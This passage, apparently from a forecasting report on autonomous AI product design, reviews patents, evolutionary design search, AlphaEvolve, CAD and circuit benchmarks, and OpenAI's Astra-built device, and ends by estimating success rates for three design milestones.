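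Patents are also useful for checking whether an idea is new. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) includes this among eight professional patent tasks, which also include searching for patents that a product might infringe and for evidence that would invalidate a patent. In the search tasks, the agent has to write its own queries and find the relevant documents in a patent collection, without a shortlist. A system attempting milestone C would need this skill to discard old ideas before anyone pays for prototypes. But a novelty search can only show that nobody has published a design, which may be because the design doesn't work.

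Companies already sell this kind of invention. Iprova, a Swiss firm, searches patents, scientific articles and technical standards for connections between a client's field and distant ones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Can We Automate Eureka Moments?*, a user enters search terms and narrows the research areas. The software presents summaries of relevant documents, the user marks the interesting ones, and the software writes a paragraph that combines them into a proposed invention. Other tools look for subjects with many signs of novelty but few strong existing inventions. Iprova's staff repeat the search, read related patents and consult the client.

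Ericsson asked Iprova for a way to create encryption keys that only two mobile phones would know. Iprova's software found research on lithium batteries, which grow tiny metal projections as they charge and discharge. The growth is random, so each battery has a changing magnetic signature that a phone held close to it can measure and turn into a key. This work led to several patents. For Panasonic, the software suggested that driverless cars could deliver parcels when their owners were not using them. Iprova (2024) also combined flexible sensors with research on how patients' chests respond to compression to come up with a resuscitation device that adjusts the depth of each compression. A healthcare company got several patents from it.

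The battery idea is a real connection between distant fields that few cryptographers would have made. But the evidence covers only patents. Iprova, which sells the service, says it is more than twenty times as efficient as conventional teams, but that figure doesn't measure how often its inventions become working devices. People also do a lot of the selecting. Eric Bonabeau, a technologist at another company who reviewed Iprova's cases for IEEE Spectrum, said that the machine cannot assess whether something is interesting.

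The article also compares a physical invention to a mathematical proof, on the grounds that an inventor, a client and a patent examiner should all be able to see its value from the text. This seems wrong for most products. These readers can see from a paragraph that a connection is new and plausible, but not whether a phone's magnetic sensor reads the same signature twice when it sits next to a speaker and a charging coil.

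### What patents leave out

A patent must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to build it, and in exchange the owner can stop others from using it. A patent can do both and still leave out most of what a product designer needs to know.

Patents mostly omit failures. An inventor who tries eleven seals before the twelfth one holds will normally describe only the twelfth. A model trained on her patent learns that this seal works, but nothing about the eleven that leaked or why they did. It therefore has little basis for predicting whether a new seal will leak, which it must do to design without correction.

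Tolerances are usually missing too, because applicants want their claims to cover as many variants as possible. A patent might describe a wall as 1 to 5 millimetres thick, while the factory drawing specifies 2.0 millimetres, plus or minus 0.1. As with the stacked parts described earlier, a few tenths of a millimetre can determine whether a product's case closes.

Patents rarely include costs, which depend heavily on quantity. A mould that costs €15,000 adds €15 to the price of each case in a run of 1,000, but only 15 cents in a run of 100,000. For the small run, a folded metal case that needs no mould might be the better design, but a model would not learn that from a patent on either case.

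Workshop knowledge stays with the machinists, and companies keep some of it secret because patenting it would make it public. Companies also sometimes patent an idea they haven't built, to deter competitors, and later decide it isn't ready for the market.

Other records fill some of these gaps. Data sheets give tolerances, suppliers publish prices, and repair forums describe many failures. Manufacturers hold the most useful records, which are the successive versions of each design and the test reports that led to each change. A model trained on those would probably learn much more about why designs fail than it could from patents, but each company has only its own records and has good reasons not to share them.

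### Ideas before and after somebody carries them out

Most studies of machine-made ideas do not develop the ideas into products. For example, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4 for ideas for physical products for college students, priced under about $50, and told the model that the products need not be clearly feasible. Ratings of such ideas are useful only if highly rated ideas tend to become good products.

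The best evidence on this concerns research ideas in computer science, not products. In an earlier study, the Stanford researchers Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared human experts' ideas with those of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The agent looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic. It then removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the agent's as more novel than the human experts'.

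Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had people carry the ideas out. They assigned ideas at random to 43 experienced researchers, 24 of whom got an idea from the agent and 19 a human one. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours each, and every one of them produced working code and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing the source. The scores run from 1 to 10:

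| Criterion | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The agent's ideas scored higher than the other group's on every criterion before execution, and lower on every criterion afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the agent's scores is statistically significant on all four criteria. Si and colleagues also found that, for most criteria, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

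One likely reason for the fall is selection. When a system picks the most impressive of many ideas, it picks partly for quality and partly for mistakes in its own judgement. If quality and mistakes both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, mistakes account for half of the winner's apparent lead on average. Reviewers impressed by the same things as the system will make some of the same mistakes until an experiment corrects them.

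It is uncertain whether products would show a similar gap. A newer model might judge its own ideas better, and an engineer can calculate in advance whether a beam will hold, which a computer scientist often can't do for a new algorithm. However, the research ideas needed only code, and their developers had scoped them to be feasible within three months, while products also have to survive manufacture and use. Untried ideas therefore seem unlikely to be more reliable for physical products than for software.

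### Search with an automatic evaluator

Search requires an automatic test that can score designs. A program generates a set of candidates, scores each one with the test, keeps the best, and varies them to make new candidates. It repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. The program's author doesn't have to know in advance what a good design looks like or build that knowledge into the program.

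For example, a search could vary how often the grain-store sensor reports and score each interval by battery life. With the currents given earlier, a sensor that reports every *t* minutes draws an average of 0.01 + 40/(60*t*) milliamps, and dividing the cells' 2,500 milliamp-hours by this gives the battery life in hours. If the search starts with reports every 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes, the scores are 2.0, 3.7, 6.6 and 10.7 years. The program keeps the best two intervals, 20 and 40 minutes, and halves and doubles each, which gives 10, 40, 20 and 80 minutes. Of these, 80 minutes scores highest, at 15.6 years. After enough rounds, the score will approach 28.5 years, which is the battery life of a sensor that never reports.

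The search worked as set up, but its author forgot to specify that the farmer needs a report every ten minutes. With that limit added, the search returns ten minutes and 3.7 years. Everyone who builds such a system has to find and fix omissions like this one, which are much harder to spot in a design with hundreds of variables.

### Circuits and an antenna

John Koza, whose criteria for human-competitive results came up earlier, produced some of the best-known early examples in the 1990s. To design an electrical filter, his team began with a minimal circuit containing a power source, a load and a piece of wire that the search could change. Each candidate was a small program for growing the circuit, with steps such as adding a capacitor, setting its value or splitting a connection. A circuit simulator calculated the output at about a hundred frequencies, and the score added up the differences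 from the output the team wanted. The software kept the best programs, exchanged sections between them and made random changes. One result was the ladder-shaped arrangement of coils and capacitors that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917.

Koza's software found the ladder using only the score to guide its search. His team chose the problem, wrote the score and decided which components and growing instructions the search could use. Within those limits, the software could arrange the circuit freely, so it did more than tune an existing design.

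A NASA group that included Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved an antenna design that was put into use on Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that each needed a compact antenna. The mission's engineers specified the frequencies, the directions in which the signal had to be strong, and the space available. The group represented an antenna as a list of commands to extend a wire or turn it, so the search could produce almost any bent and branching shape that fitted. The search scored each antenna on its simulated signal strength in the required directions and on how well it matched the radio. The resulting antenna looks like a paper clip bent out of shape.

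When the mission planners changed the orbit, the first antenna no longer suited it. The group adjusted the score to match the new requirements and evolved a replacement in about a month. The new design passed physical tests and flew on the satellites, which launched in March 2006. That is a stronger result than a patent or a high rating. The group could do this because the equations for antennas are accurate and the mission's engineers had already expressed the requirements as numbers.

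### AlphaEvolve

Most random changes break the design, so trying them wastes a lot of effort. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to make the changes instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two components. The generator is a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. AlphaEvolve thus combines past records with search, since the model's changes draw on its training data and the evaluator discards the ones that fail.

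Each candidate is a piece of code that either is the solution or constructs it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can preserve variety by keeping separate populations, or the best program of each type, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. The paper's team used the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's AI chips. A human programmer supplied task-specific instructions, a first program and the evaluator.

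AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, also lists job scheduling in data centres and hardware circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. These problems suit it because a computer can check a multiplication scheme exactly and can quickly time a program or simulate a circuit.

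Choosing the score is still hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how mathematical experts worked with AlphaEvolve. A user has to state the problem, supply a starting program, usually simple and unoptimised, and say how to evaluate the results. The experts discovered many requirements only after seeing what the system produced. They spent many months finding these hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve gave valid solutions. A farmer describing a damp grain store would start with a much less precise problem than these specialists, who work in a field where every term has an exact definition.

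### Radio chips and physics experiments

In December 2024, a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University published a method for designing the metal structures that guide signals on high-frequency radio chips. Engineers usually build these from a few familiar shapes. Sengupta's group divided the area into small squares, each of which could be metal or empty. A grid of 20 by 20 squares allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns. Fully simulating each candidate would be too slow, so the group trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict a pattern's electrical behaviour, then searched for patterns predicted to behave as they wanted. The method takes minutes, and the patterns look almost random, unlike anything an engineer would draw.

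The researchers chose which circuits to design and what signals they should pass, and the grid determined what could vary. A search that relies on predicted scores tends to find patterns whose predicted scores are too high. Sengupta has cautioned that some of the designs do not work and that human designers still have to correct them. Fully simulating the final few candidates reveals many of these errors, and measuring a finished chip reveals more.

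Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari did something similar for gravitational-wave detectors, huge instruments that use lasers to sense tiny distortions of space. In work published in 2025, they started with a deliberately over-general layout of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. A program then adjusted the parts' properties to make the simulated detector as sensitive as possible to chosen kinds of signal, under realistic limits such as laser power. It found dozens of designs that, in simulation, beat the best plans by human experts. The best of them would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space, or see about 3.7 times as far.

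The physicists picked the signals, the measure of sensitivity and the list of parts. Nobody has built one of these detectors, and doing so would take many years and a great deal of money. The designs' strengths and weaknesses are therefore known only from the simulator, which is very good for optics but includes only the noise sources the physicists put into it.

### Where the score comes from

Records of past inventions can supply working parts, unexpected analogies and a check that an idea is new. But a new combination of working parts may fail for reasons that appeared in none of the earlier designs. The fall in scores that Si and colleagues measured is unsurprising, because the ideas had been tested only by readers' opinions. Search does test its ideas, but in each of the successes above, people had already chosen the problem, defined the score and decided what could vary. Nearly all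 of these successes also came from fields where computers can calculate the result reliably.

Most practical problems don't come with a score. For the grain-store sensor, a program can compute battery life and radio range, but it could not easily compute whether the sensor hangs where damp usually starts, or whether a farmer who has had three false alarms will ignore the fourth. Building and testing prototypes would produce a true score, but far too slowly for a search that needs thousands of scores.

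One way round this would be to train a model to predict what experts think of a design. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested how well that might work. They had 27 experts score 307 product ideas, which several language-model systems had developed from 116 American patents, for qualities such as technical validity, novelty and market size. Their measure of agreement is 1 when experts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. For technical validity, agreement was −0.03 on ideas from language technology and −0.28 on ideas from materials chemistry. For novelty, it was 0.33 and 0.46.

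The experts agreed somewhat on which ideas were new but, judging from the text alone, hardly at all on how technically sound they were. They agreed rather better when asked only which ideas belonged in the upper half. Hirota and colleagues found that an automatic judge came closer to the experts when they showed it one expert's past scores than when they showed it a mixture. Such a judge could help a company screen ideas as its own staff would. Using its scores to guide a search would be dangerous, because the search would find designs that the expert would rate highly, whether or not they work.

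A more promising way is to have the system write its own tests, as the framework in *Can It Actually Work?* already does. If systems get good at this, people will no longer have to supply a score for every problem, and search could be used for many more products. But the same model would interpret the need for both the design and the test. If it wrongly assumes that the sensor will hang in open air, it will design and test the sensor for those conditions, and the sensor will pass. Asking the farmer questions would catch some of these mistakes, and trying a prototype in real grain would catch others. Even so, a system that still misreads the need in 5% of problems will solve at most 95 out of 100 on average, however good its search is, and milestones B and C both require 96.

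## Measuring what current systems can design

A forecast for any of the three milestones has to start from what systems can do now. The direct test would be the one for milestone B, but nobody has run it, and it would cost about €2 million on the earlier assumptions, so forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence. Benchmarks contain many problems, but each covers only part of a designer's work. Reports on whole products cover more of it, but most describe a single product that the developer chose.

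### Designing to a specification

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks from nine engineering fields. Graduate students and researchers wrote the tasks, and faculty members in each field reviewed them. A task might ask for a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature, within set limits on response time and overshoot. Many different controllers could meet these requirements, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. Instead, a program extracts the design from the model's response and runs it in a simulator of the kind engineers in that field use. The design passes if it meets every requirement. It also gets a score out of 100, so a stable controller that responds too slowly gets partial credit.

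Twelve models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek attempted the tasks three times each. The best overall was OpenAI's o3, which passed 34% of the time, while the older GPT-4o passed 16%. The results varied a great deal between fields. These are the five closest to physical products:

| Field | Tasks | o3 pass rate | Best pass rate of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 10 | 63% | 69% |
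| Structures | 13 | 31% | 50% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 21% | 47% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 24% | 29% |
| Analogue chips | 5 | 0% | 0% |

The same models would have scored much higher with more robotics tasks and fewer mechanical ones. Each category also has few attempts, and the 29% for mechanical systems comes from six successes in 21.

A model with a pass rate of one third might always solve the same third of the tasks, or it might solve every task a third of the time. Guo and colleagues distinguish these cases by dividing the number of tasks a model passed all three times by the number it passed at least once. In the first case the ratio is 1. In the second it is 1/19, or about 0.05, because the chance of three passes is 1/27 and the chance of at least one is 19/27. The distinction matters for forecasting because the first model has to learn new kinds of problem, while the second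 can already solve them all and may only need a way to recognise its good answers.

Guo and colleagues attribute the failures partly to models relying on patterns in text and partly to models handling trade-offs poorly. Altshuller called these trade-offs technical contradictions. A model that can recite his forty principles for resolving them may still be unable to find numbers that satisfy both sides of a trade-off.

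EngDesign accepts any design that works, so in that respect it is closer to the milestones than most later benchmarks. But people had already turned the need into numerical requirements before the models began. The 34% result is also too old to use as a starting point. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and because their three attempts were independent, they could not learn from a failed simulation, which today's agents normally can.

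### Rebuilding known parts

Most of the newer evidence comes from a narrower task, in which the system is given a finished part and has to reproduce it. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) contains 17,900 such parts from 106 families, including bevel gears, springs and twist drills. About half of the families follow published industrial standards. In the main task, the model is given four views of a part and writes a program to build it in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. In other tasks, the model edits an existing program or answers questions about a part.

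The main measure for the building task is the volume that the two shapes share, divided by the volume that they cover together. A perfect copy scores 1, but a copy can score almost as high while missing features that the part needs. For example, if a flat mounting plate measures 100 by 50 millimetres and has four screw holes 5 millimetres wide, the holes make up 1.6% of its area. A copy without the holes still scores 0.984, even though it can't be screwed in place. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also check for fine details and essential modelling operations, and combine the measures into a total score.

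For edits they measure how much of the required change the model made:

accuracy = (match after the edit − match before the edit) / (1 − match before the edit)

Suppose the task is to add those four holes to a plain plate, and the model adds only two. The match rises from 0.984 to 0.992, and the accuracy is about 0.5. Without this correction, a model that did nothing would score 0.984.

The researchers tested more than ten leading models and models built specially for CAD. On the building task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total score of the leading general-purpose models, at 0.318. Models typically failed by producing a part with the right outline but the wrong details. They also replaced difficult operations, such as the twisting cut of a drill, with simple ones, such as drawing a flat shape and giving it thickness. Editing parts was harder for them than making new ones. When the researchers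 replaced the written instruction for an edit with a picture of the desired result, every model's score fell nearly to zero, because a picture doesn't give the dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small open model on BenchCAD's parts. The model improved on the part families it had seen, but a large gap remained on families held back from training. A developer could therefore raise a score by training on similar parts without making the system much better at designing unfamiliar ones. Before using a benchmark as a starting point for a forecast, it helps to check whether the test parts resemble the training parts.

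*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) scores designs more strictly. It requires native files for FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, with a history of modelling steps that an engineer could edit later. The plate without holes would get no credit for volume on this benchmark, because a 1% error reduces that part of the score to zero. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code had the highest average score, 61%, among 13 combinations of model and agent software. Chen, Xia and Mao work for gNucleus AI, which also wrote the scoring software.

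On the 40 tasks that start from an engineering drawing, the same system averaged 85%. If every task counts equally, it must have averaged about 45% on the other 60, which start from a written description. Grading may explain some of this difference. One description, of a trussed plate, lists 86 dimensions, and a model earns full credit only if the grader can find and measure each one in the file. Still, a customer with a new need can describe it but has no drawing, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to autonomous design.

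Agents do much worse when they have to operate the CAD program through a computer desktop, as a person would. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 FreeCAD tasks, including sketching, assembly and technical drawing. The best agent completed 17.5% of them, compared with 87% for an expert. Agents can often avoid the desktop by writing code, so this score doesn't establish the limit of what AI can design. Even the expert fell short of the 96 successes in 100 that milestone B requires, which shows how high that threshold is. The comparison is loose, because milestone B allows prototypes and corrections.

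### Correct parts in the wrong place

BenchCAD 2.0 followed on 12 October 2026 and is harder and closer to engineering work. Its 100 withheld tests fall into six types. Agents build parts from dimensioned drawings, assemble parts that they are given or must first rebuild, reconstruct objects from views of them, and work out the connections on circuit boards. Chen and colleagues say the agents work in an offline sandbox, a closed computer environment where they can use tools. No language model judges the results.

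Innovation Post reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1, with each model at its maximum reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.41. Astra cost an average of $11 per test and took a median of 62 minutes, while Opus cost $28 and took 224 minutes. Running the whole set with Astra therefore costs about $1,100. Such costs help explain why there are far fewer tests of finished products than benchmarks of design files.

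The most common failure was in the assemblies. Of the part types that scored zero, between 83% and 96%, depending on the model, had the correct shape but were in the wrong place. In one rotating clamp, Astra worked out two possible positions for the 36 jaws and submitted the wrong one, so every jaw was 22 millimetres out, an error that a person glancing at the picture might well have missed.

The circuit failures were just as serious. On a board with 101 components, Astra merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply, another supply line and ground into one net (a group of electrically connected points), which would short-circuit the board if it were built. Innovation Post adds that the agents had not run specific checks for short circuits and missing connections.

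In May, models had trouble with the shape of a single part, whereas the best ones now mostly get the shape right but lose track of how parts relate. Both of the new failures look fixable. A program can quickly detect a supply line joined to ground, and checking the drawing again might have shown where the jaws go. Errors that a routine check can catch tend to disappear faster than errors that need new knowledge, so these scores could rise quickly.

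Forecasters cannot treat the scores of 0.318 in May and 0.59 in October as a trend, however, because the two versions of the test differ in their tasks, scoring and rules about tools. The increase reflects changes in the test as much as changes in the models.

### An unreleased model's score

On 3 November, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* that a newer internal model had averaged 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, compared with 0.594 for Astra. The gap to a perfect score shrank by 69%, from 0.406 to 0.125. If the reported score is right, a model that existed by early November could already get right most of what Astra got wrong in October.

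The company reported this figure itself. BenchCAD, the group that maintains the benchmark, says the scores on its leaderboard are always re-graded from the models' raw answers and never self-reported. A score in a company's announcement has not gone through that process. Diario TI noted in *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* that the reports available to it did not establish whether anyone had independently validated the results.

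There is still some reason to take the number seriously. *CUAWright* (2026), which presents software for running agents, repeated one of OpenAI's earlier measurements on the first version of BenchCAD. It reported 43.8% on 212 parts without tools, close to OpenAI's 44.4%. A single match on an easier test makes outright exaggeration less likely, but the internal model may still have trained on very similar tasks.

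OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Two weeks earlier, 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026) had reported the 0.875 score and speculation that the model would arrive soon, but OpenAI had confirmed nothing. A careful forecast would start from 0.59 as the independently measured level for October and 0.875 as a likely but unchecked level for a few weeks later.

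The tests give partial credit, so neither figure is a success rate. An average of 0.875 over 100 tests could come from 87 perfect answers, one half-right answer and 12 that earned nothing. It could also come from 100 answers that are each seven-eighths right, in which case no design would be ready to build. The average only limits how many answers can be perfect, to at most 59 for Astra and 87 for the internal model. To get 96 perfect answers, a system needs an average of at least 0.96. A score also can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long each test takes a skilled person.

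### Circuits, and how many tasks are enough

For electronics, Atopile's developers run a benchmark, EEBench, that tests how well agents do useful hardware engineering work. Hackaday reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, which is roughly level with Claude Opus 5, though Astra was cheaper and faster. When Hackaday looked at language models and circuit boards in 2024, it concluded that an engineer might as well do all the work by hand.

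Atopile is a system for creating circuit boards by writing code, and its makers designed it with AI agents in mind. They have a commercial interest in showing that agents can do this work, and perhaps also in a test that suits their tool. Their result may still be right, and they were cautious in their published comments on Astra, writing that hardware engineers' jobs were safe for a long time yet. But a forecaster should want a second circuit benchmark, from a group without a commercial interest, before relying on the 69%. Astra also made a short circuit in BenchCAD 2.0, which suggests that its work on larger boards still needs checking.

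The margin of 10 points is typical in this field because the benchmarks are small. If a system succeeds at a share *p* of all possible tasks, and a test contains *n* of them, the result will fall within about 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in 95% of tests. If *p* is 50%, that margin is 10 points for 100 tasks, about 14 for the 48 robot-engineering tasks in RLE-Bench, and about 24 for the 17 tasks in *CAD-bench*, which range from basic solids to working gear trains. So the gap between Astra's 0.59 and Opus's 0.57 on BenchCAD 2.0 could easily be chance. The gap between 0.59 and 0.875 is much too large to be chance.

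### A device that reached the factory

OpenAI's voice-controlled device for talking to Codex, its programming agent, is the best-known case of an AI system taking a product from requirements to prototype. Two employees made it as a side project to find out whether the AI system, Astra, could do the work without anyone editing its files directly. Astra helped define the requirements, then selected the components and designed the case, internal supports, circuit board and firmware (the software built into the device). This took less than a week, and an outside manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

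The difficulties arose in turning the files into prototypes. According to Innovation Post, the design violated some tolerances, included shapes that the available machines could not make, and left out details that assemblers needed. Producing a working batch took several rounds of revision. Patents mostly omit this kind of knowledge about manufacturing and assembly, and a reconstruction benchmark doesn't test it either, because somebody has already made the part in the drawing.

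Whether this would have passed milestone A depends on who revised the files. Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) attributes the revisions to OpenAI's engineers, who had to adapt the digital files to what industry could make. If the engineers changed the files themselves, the design was not autonomous. But according to Innovation Post, the two employees never corrected the files directly, so Astra may have made every change.

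Even that might not be enough. Under the rules for the milestones, people may report that the two halves of a case do not close, but may not explain that a wall is too thick for the mould and should be thinner. Manufacturers' comments often include such explanations. The rules also allow only three prototypes and require independent engineers to write the acceptance tests in advance. A side project inside the company that sells the model would not have met that last requirement.

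The case is still strong evidence for a narrower claim, that a single system can make the mechanical, electronic and software decisions for a device and have them fit together well enough for a factory to build it after corrections. As recently as 2025, AI made headlines for laying out circuit boards while an engineer did everything before and after. But the case covers only one device, which OpenAI chose, so it provides little evidence of how often Astra would succeed.

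### Work with other companies

People are more involved in the design in OpenAI's other engineering projects. The racing team Chip Ganassi Racing is trying out an agent that turns a three-dimensional scan of an existing part into an editable CAD model and prepares drawings for manufacture. This is useful when nobody has the original files. Matthew Ortman, an engineer on the team, tells the agent what to correct, and it makes the changes. The definition used here counts his corrections as editing, even though he never touches the file.

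In the work with Mazda, the models generate shapes for the front of a car, simulate the airflow and adjust the shapes to reduce drag. Mazda's engineers then weigh the promising ones against style and development cost. This is search with an automatic evaluator, and the engineers judge the qualities it doesn't measure. Akihiro Nakata, a principal engineer at Mazda, values this approach because trying dozens of variants reveals which features affect drag, so stylists can freely change the others. A second group of researchers is working on crash safety. The companies expect to report results in the coming months.

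Diario TI also reports that OpenAI's own hardware teams used 23 times as many tokens in October as in February. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the count measures how much the engineers used the models. It would rise if the models became more useful, but also if the engineers ran longer jobs or repeated the same job many times to get one good answer.

The most impressive industrial results are in chip design. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area for AMD's main graphics processor, compared with designs that engineers had already heavily optimised. It describes this as about a year's progress in less than five months. These are OpenAI's own figures, but AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture, which lends them some support because mistakes at that stage are expensive.

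When the model rewrote part of a chip, it could use software from Synopsys to verify that the new circuit did exactly what the old one had done. For the voice device, there was no equivalent program to confirm that a supplier could make the case and that a worker could assemble it. The same company's models reached expert level on the chip but needed several corrections on the device, even though the chip work looks harder. The availability of a reliable automatic check seems to predict performance better than how difficult the work is for people.

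In MIT's JARVIS challenge, 31 undergraduates built small jet engines with AI as their main design partner. A jet engine is a severe test of a design because its parts turn very fast in hot gas and small errors can destroy them. But the challenge tested the students and the AI together. Even if every engine ran perfectly, a forecaster could not tell how many would have run without the students, who could reject bad advice and notice when a part looked wrong. To learn about autonomous design from an event like this, the organisers would have to log each decision and who made it, or give some teams' problems to the AI alone. The challenge can show that beginners with AI can attempt products that used to need specialists, which matters commercially whether or not AI reaches any milestone in autonomous design.

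### Choosing the parts of a robot

A more discouraging result comes from an experiment in which the model worked alone. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) gave GPT-5.5 catalogues of real components and asked it to choose the parts for two robots, a small quadcopter and a wheeled robot that follows a line. The quadcopter needed eight types of component, with about 77 billion possible combinations, and the wheeled robot needed seven, with about 22 trillion.

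The researchers compared two ways of using the model. In the direct method, it picked the parts itself. In the other, it listed the engineering relationships the parts had to satisfy, a person corrected and extended the list, and a conventional optimisation program then searched the catalogues. The final list had 34 constraints for the quadcopter and 61 for the wheeled robot. In 30 trials of the direct method, no design could be verified as feasible under the corresponding list.

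One of the simpler constraints is that the robot must reach its target speed:

target speed ≤ π × wheel diameter × motor turns per second

If a motor turns a wheel 40 millimetres in diameter five times a second, the speed is 0.63 metres per second, and the design meets a minimum target of 0.6. If friction slows the motor by 10%, the speed falls to 0.57 and the same design fails. The catalogue doesn't give the friction, so somebody has to measure it or assume a value. Wilhelm and colleagues found that changing assumptions like this one substantially altered which designs counted as feasible.

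This weakens the result somewhat. If the final list is too strict, a design that fails it might still drive well, and GPT-5.5 had to choose without seeing the corrections a person later made to the list. It also had no optimiser in the direct trials. Newer agents can write and run their own optimisation program, which is much of the second method.

Thirty failures in a row suggest a success rate below about 10%. If the trials were independent, a method with a higher rate would fail all 30 less than 5% of the time. A model can have such a low rate without being bad at engineering. A designer who satisfies each of 61 constraints with 95% probability will satisfy all of them only 4.4% of the time, if the errors are independent. This explains how a model can give sensible answers to every question about a robot and still specify one that doesn't work.

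The results therefore reflect a way of working more than a permanent limit. A system will often miss one of many constraints when it designs by judgement alone, but it can avoid this by writing the constraints down and computing the answer. The remaining difficulty is knowing which constraints to include, and in this experiment a person still supplied some of them.

### What a reconstruction score leaves out

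A future system that scored 1.0 on BenchCAD 2.0 could use drawings of the grain-store sensor to reproduce its case, including every screw hole, and put every part in the right position. If the drawings showed the air vent on the wrong side, where grain would block it, the system would reproduce that mistake just as accurately. Its score would fall if it noticed the mistake and moved the vent.

Somebody has also chosen the problem before the test begins. A farmer who complains about mouldy grain might be better off with a fan than with a sensor, and a good designer would find that out by asking. By the time the drawing is complete, somebody has answered that question and chosen the working principle, the parts and every dimension, which are most of the decisions that make a product good or bad.

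Reconstruction also penalizes novelty. A system that replaced the humidity sensor with something cheaper and better that no one had thought of would score close to zero. EngDesign avoids this problem by accepting any design that meets the specification, but it gives no extra credit for a new solution. A system could therefore score highly on any of these benchmarks without ever having had an original idea.

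The scores also don't measure whether a product survives in use. The sensor has to run for two years despite dust, damp, drops and chewing rodents. Seals harden, contacts corrode and batteries leak. Simulators can predict some of this, and engineers can speed up ageing by testing at high temperature, but nobody can score durability in the hour or so that Astra took for each test.

*CADEngBench* (2026) narrows the gap between scoring well on a benchmark and designing a product that works. It checks whether a CAD model still behaves sensibly when someone changes its dimensions, whether it responds to load like a reference part in simulation, and whether its joints are valid. Current AI models do poorly on edits that affect function and on precise assembly, much as they did on BenchCAD. Tests like this still begin with a requirement that a person wrote.

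### The starting point for each milestone

Milestone A needs one success with a known kind of product. OpenAI's device came close, and the remaining doubts are mostly about how much people helped and who wrote the tests. A developer can also keep trying until one attempt succeeds. A system that succeeds with only 10% of problems has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. Some current system could probably pass, at least with a simple product, if a developer paid for a few dozen attempts and let outsiders judge them. The date of this milestone depends more on when somebody organises the test than on further progress in AI.

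Milestone B is much further off, though it is hard to say by how much. For a product with a case and a circuit board, Astra's 0.59 on BenchCAD 2.0 and 69% on EEBench could serve as rough chances of getting each part right. Multiplying them gives a 41% chance of getting both right. This estimate is too high in some ways, since partial credit inflates the BenchCAD score and neither test requires the system to identify the need or make the design manufacturable. It may be too low in other ways, since a clamp with 36 jaws is more complicated than most household products, and milestone B lets the system build up to three prototypes and fix the problems it finds.

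If the internal model's 0.875 is right, the same calculation gives 60%, with no improvement in electronics. A forecaster might reasonably put the present success rate on milestone B's problems anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how she weighs the robot experiment against the newer benchmarks. Even the top of that range is far below the 97% or 98% that a system needs for a good chance of passing. Reaching that level from 50% would require cutting the failure rate by a factor of about twenty.

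No comparable number exists for milestone C. None of these benchmarks requires a new design, and the voice device was an unusual combination of familiar parts that no patent professional has examined for this purpose. Since C is at least as hard as B, the evidence gives only an upper limit on the success rate for C, and forecasters have to guess how far below it the actual rate is. A test smaller than the full 100 problems could replace that guess with a rough success rate. Giving a current agent 20 needs that no existing product meets, and following them through to prototypes, would cost about €400,000.

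## Forecasting from the length of tasks AI can complete

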